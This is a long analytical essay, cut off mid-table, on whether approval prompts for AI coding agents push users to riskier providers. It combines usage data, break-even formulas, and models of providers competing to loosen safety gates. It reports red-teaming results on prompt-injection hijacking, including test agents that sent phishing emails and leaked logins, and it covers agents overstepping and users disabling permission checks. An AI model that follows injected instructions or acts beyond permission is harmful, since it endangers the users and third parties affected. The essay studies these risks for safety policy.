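OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets customers send requests to models from many providers. Between January and June 2026, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% of usage on OpenRouter, according to the AFP report. Usage is measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

Most of the fall came before the June order, so the order is unlikely to be the main cause. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) put Google at about 13%, Anthropic at 12% and OpenAI at 10% in a snapshot from 14 April. Their combined share of 35% had already fallen by about 20 of the 22 points two months before the order.

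The April figure may be somewhat too low, because the Chinese company Xiaomi offered one of its models for free between 18 March and 2 April. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* leaves that period out of its charts for the model because it would have distorted the shares. Xiaomi had about 13% of tokens in the April snapshot. Even if all of Xiaomi's tokens are excluded, the three American companies would have had about 40%, and two-thirds of the fall would still have come before the order.

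Usage can also grow while its share of the total falls. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated weekly usage on OpenRouter for closed models from four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI).

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
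| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Over the first half of 2026, the four companies' tokens nearly tripled while their share fell by 39 points. Other models accounted for 83% of the growth. Even though the American companies' own use grew, some of the work that went to other models would have gone to them if the alternatives had been worse. But people also use more of something when it is cheap. A firm that pays a few dollars to have an open model check a million old invoices might not have run the job at six times the price.

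Reporters at the time most often gave cost as the explanation. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) linked the surge in Chinese models to customers' efforts to spend less on AI. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported that concern about costs was driving a boom in companies' use of software that sends simple queries to small, cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models.

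On Vercel's AI Gateway, open-weight models handled 29% of tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but received less than 4% of spending. The four largest American providers received 95%. For coding agents, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending. Customers seem to have moved mostly cheap, high-volume work to open-weight models and kept paying the established companies for agents whose mistakes are expensive.

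OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, puts it at about 1% of global spending on running AI models. He quotes Frank Nagle, an MIT economist, who says OpenRouter attracts people more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to make switching between models easy.

Even complete data on which models people use would not show whether they face fewer approval prompts. OpenRouter records which model answers a request, but approval prompts usually belong to the scaffold. If the invoicing firm replaced Claude with DeepSeek inside the same scaffold, OpenRouter would record a lost customer for Anthropic, though the firm's programmer would still answer the same prompts. If she kept Claude and turned off every prompt, OpenRouter's data would not show the change.

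### Customers who stay

Before 2026, customers were slow to switch even for a better deal. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models handled 80% of tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open ones and performed only about 10% better on standard tests. Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving these customers to the better model would have cut average prices by more than 70%.

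Their comparison covers only price and test scores, so a customer who stayed may have had good reasons that they could not measure. Nagle mentions the cost of rebuilding systems around a new model and worries about reliability, regulation and security. Taboga adds that people who move have to set up an agent's permissions and connections again. Approval rules can therefore discourage users from switching. Half of Claude Code's command-line users have written their own rules, which they would have to recreate in another product.

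Suppose the invoicing firm pays $20 a day for each programmer's use of a closed model. An open model at a sixth of the price would save about $17. Answering 60 prompts at 15 seconds each costs the firm $15 of a programmer's time. By this rough calculation, the prompts cost about as much as a price difference that most OpenRouter customers accepted in 2025. The prompts are also easier to avoid than the higher price, because a programmer can switch them off herself.

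An approval request that stops an agent overnight delays the work by far more than 15 seconds. Some customers do switch providers when they can save enough money. Taboga cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. OpenRouter's 2026 figures also suggest that its customers have become much less loyal since Nagle and Yue's study, though Taboga warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

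*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its total usage. It interprets this as weak sensitivity to price. The finding doesn't establish that, because expensive models tend to be better, and customers who care about price may still pay for quality. The finding fits better with a divided market, in which customers pay more for demanding work and choose cheaper models for the rest.

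Surveys of agent users are more relevant to approval prompts than token counts, because they cover the product that contains the gate. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers more than 15,000 professional developers. The share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% in the survey period of May to July 2026, and approval prompts remained its default throughout. Over the same period, Codex rose from 3% to 16% and Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. OpenCode, an open-source agent, reached 7%.

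Claude Code more than doubled its share, which suggests that default prompts alone weren't enough to drive developers away, though it might have grown even faster without them. JetBrains did not report why developers chose one agent over another, so OpenCode's 7% doesn't show how many people switched to avoid gates. Using OpenCode also doesn't have to mean using an open-weight model, since Hugging Face's guide named it among the agents that people had been running on Claude.

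Large companies behaved similarly. The Information reported that many had stuck with Claude Code even though their costs had surged, Codex had improved and Chinese open models had become much more capable.

In Ramp's data, the share of businesses buying AI that pay for platforms serving open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that this growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

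Nolan names lower cost, more control over data and the freedom to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job). Thomson Reuters moved some document-review work from Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, saying specialised models can do such work at lower cost. The legal technology firm Harvey trained its own model on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that it outperformed leading American models on complex legal tasks. Neither company is reported to have mentioned approval prompts.

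### How much displacement do approval requirements cause?

Nobody has measured how many users move to less careful providers because of approval prompts. None of these cases and surveys identifies a user who moved for that reason. Firms that chose open models in 2026 mostly wanted to save money or control their own systems.

Some people must have tried an agent, disliked the prompts and installed another one, though they would be hard to find in this data. But approval prompts probably account for a small part of the movement to open models so far. In Ramp's data, the increase in businesses using open models from January to July, for all reasons, was 1.6% of AI-buying businesses. The data leaves out firms that run a free model on their own machines, so 1.6% is not a strict upper limit on the movement caused by prompts.

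Users may rarely switch providers because approval gates are easy to turn off. A Claude Code user who can turn off every prompt has no need to switch products to avoid them. The evidence therefore applies to gates that users can remove, and is less informative about gates that a law or an employer makes compulsory. A compulsory gate would most affect the users who start sessions with permission checks off, which happens in a quarter of sessions. Some would accept prompts to keep using the best model, and others would leave. The number who would leave is unknown, but it probably depends on whether the gate required approval for every command or only for a few irreversible ones.

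Anthropic's change of default in August 2026 could help answer this question because it left out Enterprise customers at first. If prompts had been driving users away, departures from the Pro, Max and Team plans should have fallen after the change, relative to departures from Enterprise. Large companies change suppliers more slowly than individuals, so the comparison would have to measure each group against its own earlier trend. Anthropic has the data on who left, but it would have to ask them what they use now to learn whether they switched to something less safe.

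## When would displacement cancel the safety gain?

Nobody has measured how many users switch to more dangerous agents because of approval requirements. We can still work out how many would have to switch before the requirements did more harm than good, and then consider whether that many are likely to.

### The break-even condition

Suppose 100 similar firms use one provider's agent without an approval gate and have 100 accidents a year. The provider adds a gate that prevents 60% of accidents. Ten firms leave because of the gate and move to a laxer provider, where accidents are three times as common as they were at the first provider before the gate. The 90 firms that stay now have 36 accidents instead of 90, and the ten that left have 30 instead of 10. The total falls from 100 to 66, so the gate still prevents about a third of the accidents. If accidents were ten times as common at the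 new provider, the ten firms would have 100 accidents, and the total would rise to 136.

Let e be the share of harm that the gate prevents among people who keep it, and d the share of use that moves elsewhere. The risk ratio, m, is the expected harm per unit of use at the new provider, divided by the harm at the original provider with its gate off. Harm with the gate, relative to harm without it, is then

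(1 − d)(1 − e) + dm

The gate helps if this is less than 1. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

d(m − 1) < e(1 − d)

The left side is the extra harm among people who leave, and the right side is the harm prevented among people who stay. Solving for d gives the largest share of use that can leave before the gate backfires:

d < e ÷ (e + m − 1)

A gate that prevents 60% of harm loses its whole safety gain if 23% of users move to a provider three times as dangerous as the original was without the gate, or if 6% move to one ten times as dangerous. If the new provider is exactly as dangerous as the original was without the gate, the gate still reduces total harm unless everyone leaves. If the new provider is less dangerous than that, even the people who leave are safer than they were before the gate, so the gate reduces harm however many go.

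For real gates, the only convenient values of e come from Anthropic's tester study, in which automated review stopped 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. They give these limits on displacement:

| Share of harm prevented | New provider twice as dangerous (m = 2) | New provider ten times as dangerous (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 47% | 9% |
| 13.6% | 12% | 1.5% |

These values of e are borrowed detection rates and serve only as illustrations. A gate that stops 89% of dangerous commands could prevent much less than 89% of the harm if the commands it misses are the most destructive ones, or if agents find another way to do what it blocked. It could prevent more than 89% if it catches the most destructive commands more reliably than others.

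The objection is strongest in the bottom right of the table, where a weak gate does net harm once about one user in 67 leaves for a much more dangerous agent. Gates that constantly ask for approval are the most likely to fall into this category, because frequent prompts tire reviewers and give users a reason to leave. A gate that interrupts rarely and catches most dangerous commands can lose far more users before it does net harm.

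### Users who switch the gate off

Some people stay with the provider but bypass the gate. If they make up a share b of use, they cause as much harm as they would have without a gate, and only the remaining 1 − d − b benefits from it. The condition becomes

d(m − 1) < e(1 − d − b)

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission checks off. With b = 25%, the limits on displacement fall by a quarter:

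| Share of harm prevented | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 35% | 7% |
| 13.6% | 9% | 1.1% |

Users who bypass a gate shrink its benefit but can't turn it into a loss. If nobody leaves for another provider, the left side of the condition is zero, and the gate helps as long as someone keeps it on.

A provider might therefore remove the off switch. This would protect the former bypassers who stayed, but some would leave. Each unit of use that stays reduces harm by e, and each unit that leaves increases it by m − 1, so the original formula applies to this group alone. With prompts that stop 13.6% of harm and a destination twice as dangerous, removing the switch increases total harm if more than 12% of the bypassers' use moves away. With automated review, the threshold is 47%. So a provider has good reason to improve a gate before making it compulsory.

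### Counting the lost work

A gate can reduce harm and still cost more than it saves. Let L be the expected yearly loss from agent accidents per programmer with no gate, and C the yearly cost of the gate for each programmer who keeps it. The gate pays for itself if

L × [e(1 − d − b) − d(m − 1)] > C × (1 − d − b)

For the invoicing firm's programmer, 60 prompts a day cost $3,750 a year. If every programmer keeps the prompts and they prevent 13.6% of the harm, the prompts are worthwhile only where accidents would otherwise cost more than about $27,600 per programmer each year. If a quarter of use bypasses the prompts and 5% moves to agents twice as dangerous, this threshold rises to about $58,000.

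Few firms are likely to lose that much per programmer to an agent's mistakes, so constant prompting seems to cost more than it saves even without displacement. Displacement makes the tradeoff about twice as bad.

Suppose instead that automated review prevents 89% of the harm and that answering its few questions costs $310 per programmer a year. Even if 5% of use moves to agents that are twice as dangerous, the review saves more than it costs once expected annual losses exceed about $370 per programmer.

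These figures leave out any savings for people who move to a cheaper model. They are also based on someone being there to answer approval requests, so they understate the cost when an agent stops overnight to wait for an answer. L should also include other people's losses. If the agent corrupts the tax table, customers receive wrong invoices and may pay the wrong tax. The firm might ignore part of that loss when it chooses its settings, but a regulator should count it.

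### How much more dangerous are open-weight agents?

Measuring m directly would require accident rates for similar tasks at both providers, which nobody has published. The best substitute is a test that counts how often prompt injection hijacks an agent.

In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents built on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. If m were 12, a gate that prevents 89% of harm could lose at most 7.5% of use before it increased total harm, and one that prevents 13.6% could lose only 1.2%.

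That ratio is out of date. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and used whichever worked best against it. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after its break-in. CAISI also ran software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

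Other recent open-weight models have improved too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection compared its model Beam with several competitors. On standard hijacking tests, attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash 17.9% and 10% of the time, but almost never against its successor, V4.1 Flash, or against Kimi K3. Someone who moves to a current open-weight model may therefore lose little protection against well-known attacks, but they could still lose a lot against a determined attacker who adapts to the model.

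A hijacking ratio also isn't the same as m, because agents cause harm in other ways. If w is the share of harm at the original provider that comes from hijacking, then

m = w × (ratio for hijacking) + (1 − w) × (ratio for all other harm)

Suppose the new model is 12 times as easy to hijack but otherwise equally safe. Then m is 2.1 if hijacking causes 10% of the harm at the original provider, and 6.5 if it causes half. For most firms, ordinary mistakes and overeagerness probably cause more accidents than attackers do, which would put m closer to 2.1.

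Agents seem to differ less in ordinary overstepping. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the worst combination of model, scaffold and reasoning effort overstepped 2.5 times as often as the best, but Qu and colleagues found a 25-fold difference between two scaffolds running the same model. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold may therefore add little risk of this kind, but moving to a scaffold that never pauses for approval could add a great deal.

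### A closed model can be the riskier one

The value of m depends heavily on which model a user starts with, as results from the largest public hijacking contest show. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted as successful if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also left no sign of this in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed American models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, was in between at 4.8%.

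A user who moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2 would have faced about 10 times the risk of hijacking. A user who moved to Kimi K2 from Gemini 2.5 Pro would have faced 0.6 times the risk, so the switch would have made her safer in this respect.

The ratio can also reverse when a provider releases a new version. Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks against every model and added Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 30% on Kimi K2. Switching to Kimi K2 would have reduced the risk of hijacking by about a third for a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly doubled it for a user of Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is approximate because Kimi K2 cannot read images and faced a slightly smaller set of attacks.

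The contest has other limits. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually can't. They also chose how much effort to spend on each model, though the organisers hid the models' names. Several companies whose models were tested sponsored the contest or employed some of the paper's authors. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact ratios matter less now than the size of the differences. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that resistance to hijacking did not consistently follow a model's general ability, so a firm can't assume that the model with the best test scores is the hardest to hijack.

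### Claude Code and Codex

In Trajectory Labs' July 2026 comparison of two closed providers, the choice of model affected attack success more than the gate did. With no gate, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex as against the newest Claude models (19.03% versus 0.09%). Codex's automated review reduced successful attacks by a factor of just over three.

If these figures are right, a programmer who left Codex because its reviewer annoyed her and ran Claude with every check off would be much less exposed to hijacking. Someone who made the opposite move would face about 63 times the risk. So whether a provider uses gates is a poor guide to how dangerous its agents are.

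Anthropic paid for this evaluation and published it to promote its own product, which came out best. But Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have trained its models on them. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same browser tools, which made the comparison fairer but left out the protections that each company builds into its own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared.

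The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the comparison. This might have disadvantaged the newer Claude models, since related models often share weaknesses, or helped them, if Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses the attacks relied on.

The ratio of 200 is very uncertain. If the 0.09% is an average over the three newest Claude models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and two more successes would have cut the ratio to about 100. Even then, the difference between the models would be far larger than the effect of Codex's gate. But the test covered only hijacking, so it doesn't show which agent is less likely to delete the wrong table by mistake.

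### Who leaves, and what they take with them

The formula uses the share of usage that leaves, which can be much larger than the share of users who leave. Suppose 5% of a provider's users leave, and each runs agents ten times as much as a user who stays. About a third of all usage then leaves with them. In the table of limits without bypass, only automated review with m = 2 could still produce a net safety gain after such a loss.

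Heavy users have the strongest reason to leave, because approval requirements slow work the most in long unattended runs and when one person supervises several agents. Their tasks may also be more dangerous than average, since nobody is watching. But a skilled team might run an open-weight model in a sandbox with no access to live data, and could be safer there than an average customer at the original provider. The formula would need the risk ratio for the users who leave, which could be higher or lower than the ratio for all users.

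The value of m may also differ between everyday accidents and catastrophes. A less capable model may make more small mistakes but be less able to cause a disaster. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart told agents to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models.

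If a catastrophe required an agent that could complete such an attack, moving to Kimi K3 might reduce its risk to about a sixth, and displacement would add to the safety gain. But the evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A malicious user might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. The advantage may also be short-lived, since Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, which was released a month earlier and reached only step 11.

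It makes sense to calculate the break-even point separately for repairable accidents and for catastrophes, because the same approval requirement could lead to fewer deleted files but a higher chance of catastrophe, or the reverse.

Finally, the provider can no longer see what happens to people who leave. Suppose a gate prevents 13.6% of harm, but 5% of use moves to agents ten times as dangerous as the provider's agent was before the gate. The provider's records would show 18% less harm than before, while total harm would have risen by 32%. To notice the rise, someone would have to count accidents at other providers and among people who run models on their own machines.

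Later harm also becomes harder to prevent when providers can no longer see what these users are doing. The provider of a hosted model can fix a weakness for all its customers at once or cut off an account that is attacking others, but it can't do either for a model that users run on their own computers. CAISI also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, however well those safeguards performed in a test.

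### How much displacement is likely?

The available figures for AI agents suggest that d is small so far. Among businesses that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose by 1.6 percentage points, from all causes, in the first seven months of 2026. Suppose approval prompts caused the whole rise and each of those businesses moved all its work. With a quarter of use bypassing the gate, prompts that prevent only 13.6% of harm would still reduce total harm unless the new agents were more than about seven times as dangerous. With automated review and no bypass, the new agents would have to be about 55 times as dangerous to cancel the safety gain.

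Users could easily switch these gates off, though, so the figures are weak evidence about compulsory ones. Other markets with compulsory restrictions give some idea of what people do when they can't opt out.

#### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require adult websites to verify their visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, while two of its main competitors kept operating without checks. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed about 555,000 computers and phones from 2022 through 2024. They compared devices in states that Pornhub had blocked with devices in states it had not, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after. Their tracking software recorded visits even when someone used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

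Before the shutdowns, about half of the time on the 25 largest sites was already going to sites that ignored the laws. The other half, 2.39 minutes per device per week, went to sites that complied. By the second month after a shutdown, that time had divided as follows:

| What happened to time on complying sites | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued there, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
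| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

In the formula, b is 59% and d is 21%. The remaining time stopped, so it caused no harm. If agent users reacted in the same proportions, total harm would fall only if m was below 2, and the whole reduction would come from people who stopped using agents. Less viewing is arguably a success for an age check, but less use of AI agents would mostly mean lost work.

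Bypass also seems to have reduced displacement. Of the time that did not continue through a VPN, half moved and half stopped. If VPNs had not existed and their users had split the same way, d would have been about 50%. This is a guess, since people who set up a VPN may be more determined than others, but it suggests that preventing bypass could greatly increase displacement.

The study also illustrates the problem of lost sight. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on adult sites overall fell by only 8%. The heaviest third of the devices that ever visited an adult site accounted for about 95% of the time spent on such sites, so the number of users who left would be a poor measure of how much use left with them.

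In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Google searches. They compared each state that passed a law with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar trend. After three months, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for a site that ignored the laws were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The percentages have different baselines, so a 48.1% rise in searches for one site may not offset a 51% fall for another. Google also locates searchers by their internet address, so someone using a VPN may appear to be in another state. Brown and colleagues' figures are therefore more useful for estimating d, although their data exclude private browsing windows and come mostly from desktop computers.

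The main weakness in the comparison with AI agents is that Pornhub blocked visitors in most of these states instead of asking for proof of age, so they couldn't accept the check and continue. A programmer can answer an approval prompt in seconds. Changing websites is also free and takes one click, whereas a firm that changes agents has to reconnect its tools and rewrite its permissions. For both reasons, 21% is probably too high for most approval requirements.

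#### Deposit limits in Dutch online gambling

A Dutch rule works more like an approval requirement. Since October 2024, people who gamble online have had to contact the operator to set a monthly deposit limit above €350, or €150 if they are under 24. Anyone who finds this too much trouble can use an unlicensed site instead.

Licensed online operators' gross gaming revenue, roughly the amount that players lose, fell sharply afterwards. It dropped by 18.5% in 2025, after growing by 4.9% in 2024, according to the gambling regulator's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). That left it 22% below where another year of 4.9% growth would have put it. This shortfall can't be used as a value for d, because the limits were meant to reduce players' losses. The regulator also attributes part of the fall to a higher gambling tax.

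Most players have stayed in the legal market. The regulator's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* puts their share at 91% or 95%, depending on how it counts people who use both legal and illegal sites. These are shares of players, not of money. If the other 9% each lost ten times as much as a legal player, about half of all losses would be on illegal sites. Such a difference is plausible because the limits most obstruct people who want to deposit large sums.

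The figures also cannot isolate the effect of the deposit limits, because other changes happened at around the same time. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging Kansspelbelasting* (2026) tried to measure the effect of the tax increase and concluded that several changes had come too close together to attribute any shift between legal and illegal gambling to the tax. Similarly, an AI provider that changes its approval requirements, prices and model in the same month will be unable to tell which change made customers leave.

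Agent users can leave more easily than gamblers can. Unlicensed gambling operators break the law, and a player may doubt that they will pay out, whereas a firm can openly switch to an open-weight model. But the deposit rule is meant to make people gamble less, while an approval requirement is meant to let work go ahead safely. Requiring approval for about five actions a day gives most users much less reason to look elsewhere than the deposit rule gives gamblers.

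#### Carbon leakage

The EU emissions trading system requires power stations and heavy industry to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Economists have long worried about a similar displacement here, called carbon leakage, in which companies respond to the cost by moving production and its emissions to countries without such a rule.

In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) tested whether the EU's emissions trading system had led multinationals to move emissions elsewhere. Multinationals were the companies best placed to do this because they already operated in several countries. The researchers used the emissions that 1,122 of them reported for each region between 2007 and 2014, including 261 with operations covered by the EU system. They found no evidence that these 261 companies had shifted emissions out of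 Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies.

This suggests that a modest cost doesn't necessarily drive people away, even when the rule covers only part of the world. But allowances were cheap for much of that period, and the EU gave many away to industries it thought might leave. Moving a steelworks also takes years, while a programmer can install another agent in an afternoon.

The harm also differs. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so m depends only on how much dirtier production is abroad. If a foreign steelworks emits 1.5 times as much per tonne of steel, a policy that cuts emissions per tonne at home by 10% can lose about 17% of production to foreign plants before global emissions rise. At a risk ratio of 12, a gate that prevented the same 10% of harm could lose less than 1% of use to other providers before total harm rose.

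## How strongly does competition push providers to loosen gates?

Competition gives a provider a reason to loosen approval requirements whenever it expects to earn more from new customers than it will pay for extra accidents. In 2026, some providers replaced approval prompts with automated review, but new consumer agents still asked before purchases. Anthropic made the clearest retreat under competitive pressure, but it retreated from a promise to pause development, and a pause would have cost far more than an approval prompt.

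### Two providers decide whether to keep asking

Suppose providers A and B each have a million customers, and each customer brings in $200 of profit a year. Both providers' agents ask for approval before they run commands. If only A drops this requirement, 50,000 of B's customers switch to A, which moves $10 million of annual profit from B to A. But A also expects to lose an extra $4 million a year to accidents, through refunds, legal claims and customers who leave after a disaster.

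A therefore gains $6 million by loosening alone. B can then keep its gate and lose $10 million, or loosen too, win its customers back and pay $4 million for accidents. These are the changes in yearly profit, in millions of dollars:

| | B keeps its gate | B loosens its gate |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its gate | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: +6 |
| A loosens its gate | A: +6, B: −10 | A: −4, B: −4 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by loosening its gates, whatever the other does, so both loosen and end up $4 million worse off than if neither had.

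Now suppose the extra accidents would cost the provider $15 million. A would lose $5 million by loosening its gate alone. Even if B had already loosened its gate, A would lose $10 million by keeping its own and $15 million by loosening it. Both companies therefore keep their gates without needing a promise from each other.

Looser gates may also attract people who did not use agents before. Let S be the profit on customers taken from the rival, N the profit on new customers, and K the added cost of accidents to the provider. Loosening pays if

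S + N > K

If both providers loosen, neither takes customers from the other, so each gains N − K. Both would prefer that neither had loosened if

N < K < S + N

If K is smaller than N, both companies profit from looser gates, but their customers or other people may suffer more accidents.

A small number of departures can start this process. At $200 a customer, A covers its $4 million in accident costs once 2% of B's customers, or 20,000 people, switch. So the small amount of displacement found so far doesn't rule out strong competitive pressure. A provider also has to act on a forecast, and it may overestimate how many customers an approval prompt drives away.

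The result depends heavily on who pays for accidents. If the extra accidents cost $40 million in total, A's $4 million covers a tenth of the damage. A would keep its gate if it had to pay more than a quarter of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms fall on third parties or are hard to trace. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

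### When restraint can last

Real providers make this decision repeatedly, which can help them keep their gates. Suppose B would respond to A's change by loosening its own gate a year later and never restoring it. A would gain $6 million in the first year and lose $4 million in every later year, compared with a market where both had kept their gates. If A values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, it does better to keep its gate when

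4δ ÷ (1 − δ) > 6

This holds if δ is above 0.6. Most companies value next year's money at much more than 60 cents on the dollar, so two providers could both keep their gates without any agreement. But B has to notice the change. Any customer can check default settings, whereas a company can hide how it trains and tests its models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that face a common risk of disaster. In their model, the firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

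New companies may also have less to lose from safety violations. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modelled an established AI company and a newcomer that can commit more violations before its reputation suffers. The established company has to devote more of its training data to safety, which lowers its model's performance, so the newcomer can match it with less data. Over part of the range studied, the amount the newcomer needs grows only as the established company's data raised to the power 0.75. If the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. The analysis uses a statistical model much simpler than a working agent, and it assumes that newcomers face less scrutiny. Still, it suggests that relying on reputation to keep providers safe could restrain a large provider while helping a careless one enter the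 market.

Accident costs may also arrive too late to influence a decision. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies race for a prize, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps instead of one and always earns more in that round, but it brings a growing risk of a setback at the end. A company that finishes behind never faces that setback. Similarly, a small agent provider could drop its approval prompts, fail to attract enough customers and close before anyone could make it pay for the accidents.

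In other ways, the two-provider game overstates the pressure. S is smaller when users can turn the prompts off instead of leaving, as they can in Claude Code. The table also leaves out the option of building a gate that interrupts people less and catches more. A provider that manages this gains customers and has fewer accidents, so profit and safety don't conflict.

### Can competition make agents safer?

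The invoicing firm competes too, and it may lose customers if its agent corrupts their tax records. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this kind of competition. In the paper's setup, one provider sells model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates fees with the firms, which can do further safety training themselves before they compete for customers.

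A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's work. More data reduces accidents, which lowers the second part of the cost at a rate that depends on β. The cost a would remain even with a perfectly trained model.

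Tsoy finds that the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, sells more and takes business from its rivals. That is a gain for the firm but partly a loss for the others. Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm's own incentive to cut accident costs, divided by the incentive that would be best for the whole industry, is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

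where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.3. If β is 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than the industry as a whole would choose.

More competition doesn't always make agents safer, because it also reduces the profit that each firm can protect by avoiding accidents. With the same γ and β, going from two firms to five lowers the safety data behind each firm's model by about 17%, as long as the firms are still adding their own data. The five firms invest more than they would if they coordinated, but less than two firms would. Investing more than the level that maximizes industry profit may still be too little for the public, since industry profit doesn't include the harm that accidents do to consumers.

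The model provider may invest too little because the firms keep part of the benefit of its work. If the provider has half the bargaining power, charges subscriptions and has ρ = 0.5, it collects about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding their own data. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't. In the model, the firms make up the difference themselves, at a higher cost. The invoicing firm can't always do that. It can make its database connection read-only, but it can't retrain the provider's automated reviewer.

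Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to gates. Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it includes no competition, and that provider pays nothing for accidents. The analysis covers small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes that spending on safety never makes a model less useful. That is reasonable for collecting better data to train a reviewer, but an approval prompt that stops an agent until morning does make the agent less useful. The result therefore supports the idea that customers will pay for better gates, but it provides little evidence about whether they will put up with slower ones.

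### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also model a provider and a firm that adapts the provider's technology. But in their model, if a regulator sets a low safety standard for the firm alone, the final product can be less safe than with no standard.

The simplest version of their model treats safety as a single number. The provider brings it from zero to x, the firm raises it further to y, and the two share revenue that grows with y. Suppose revenue is 2y and they split it equally, so each receives y. The provider pays x² for its work and the firm pays (y − x)². These values give the following results, where the last two columns show each company's revenue minus its costs:

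| Minimum standard | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
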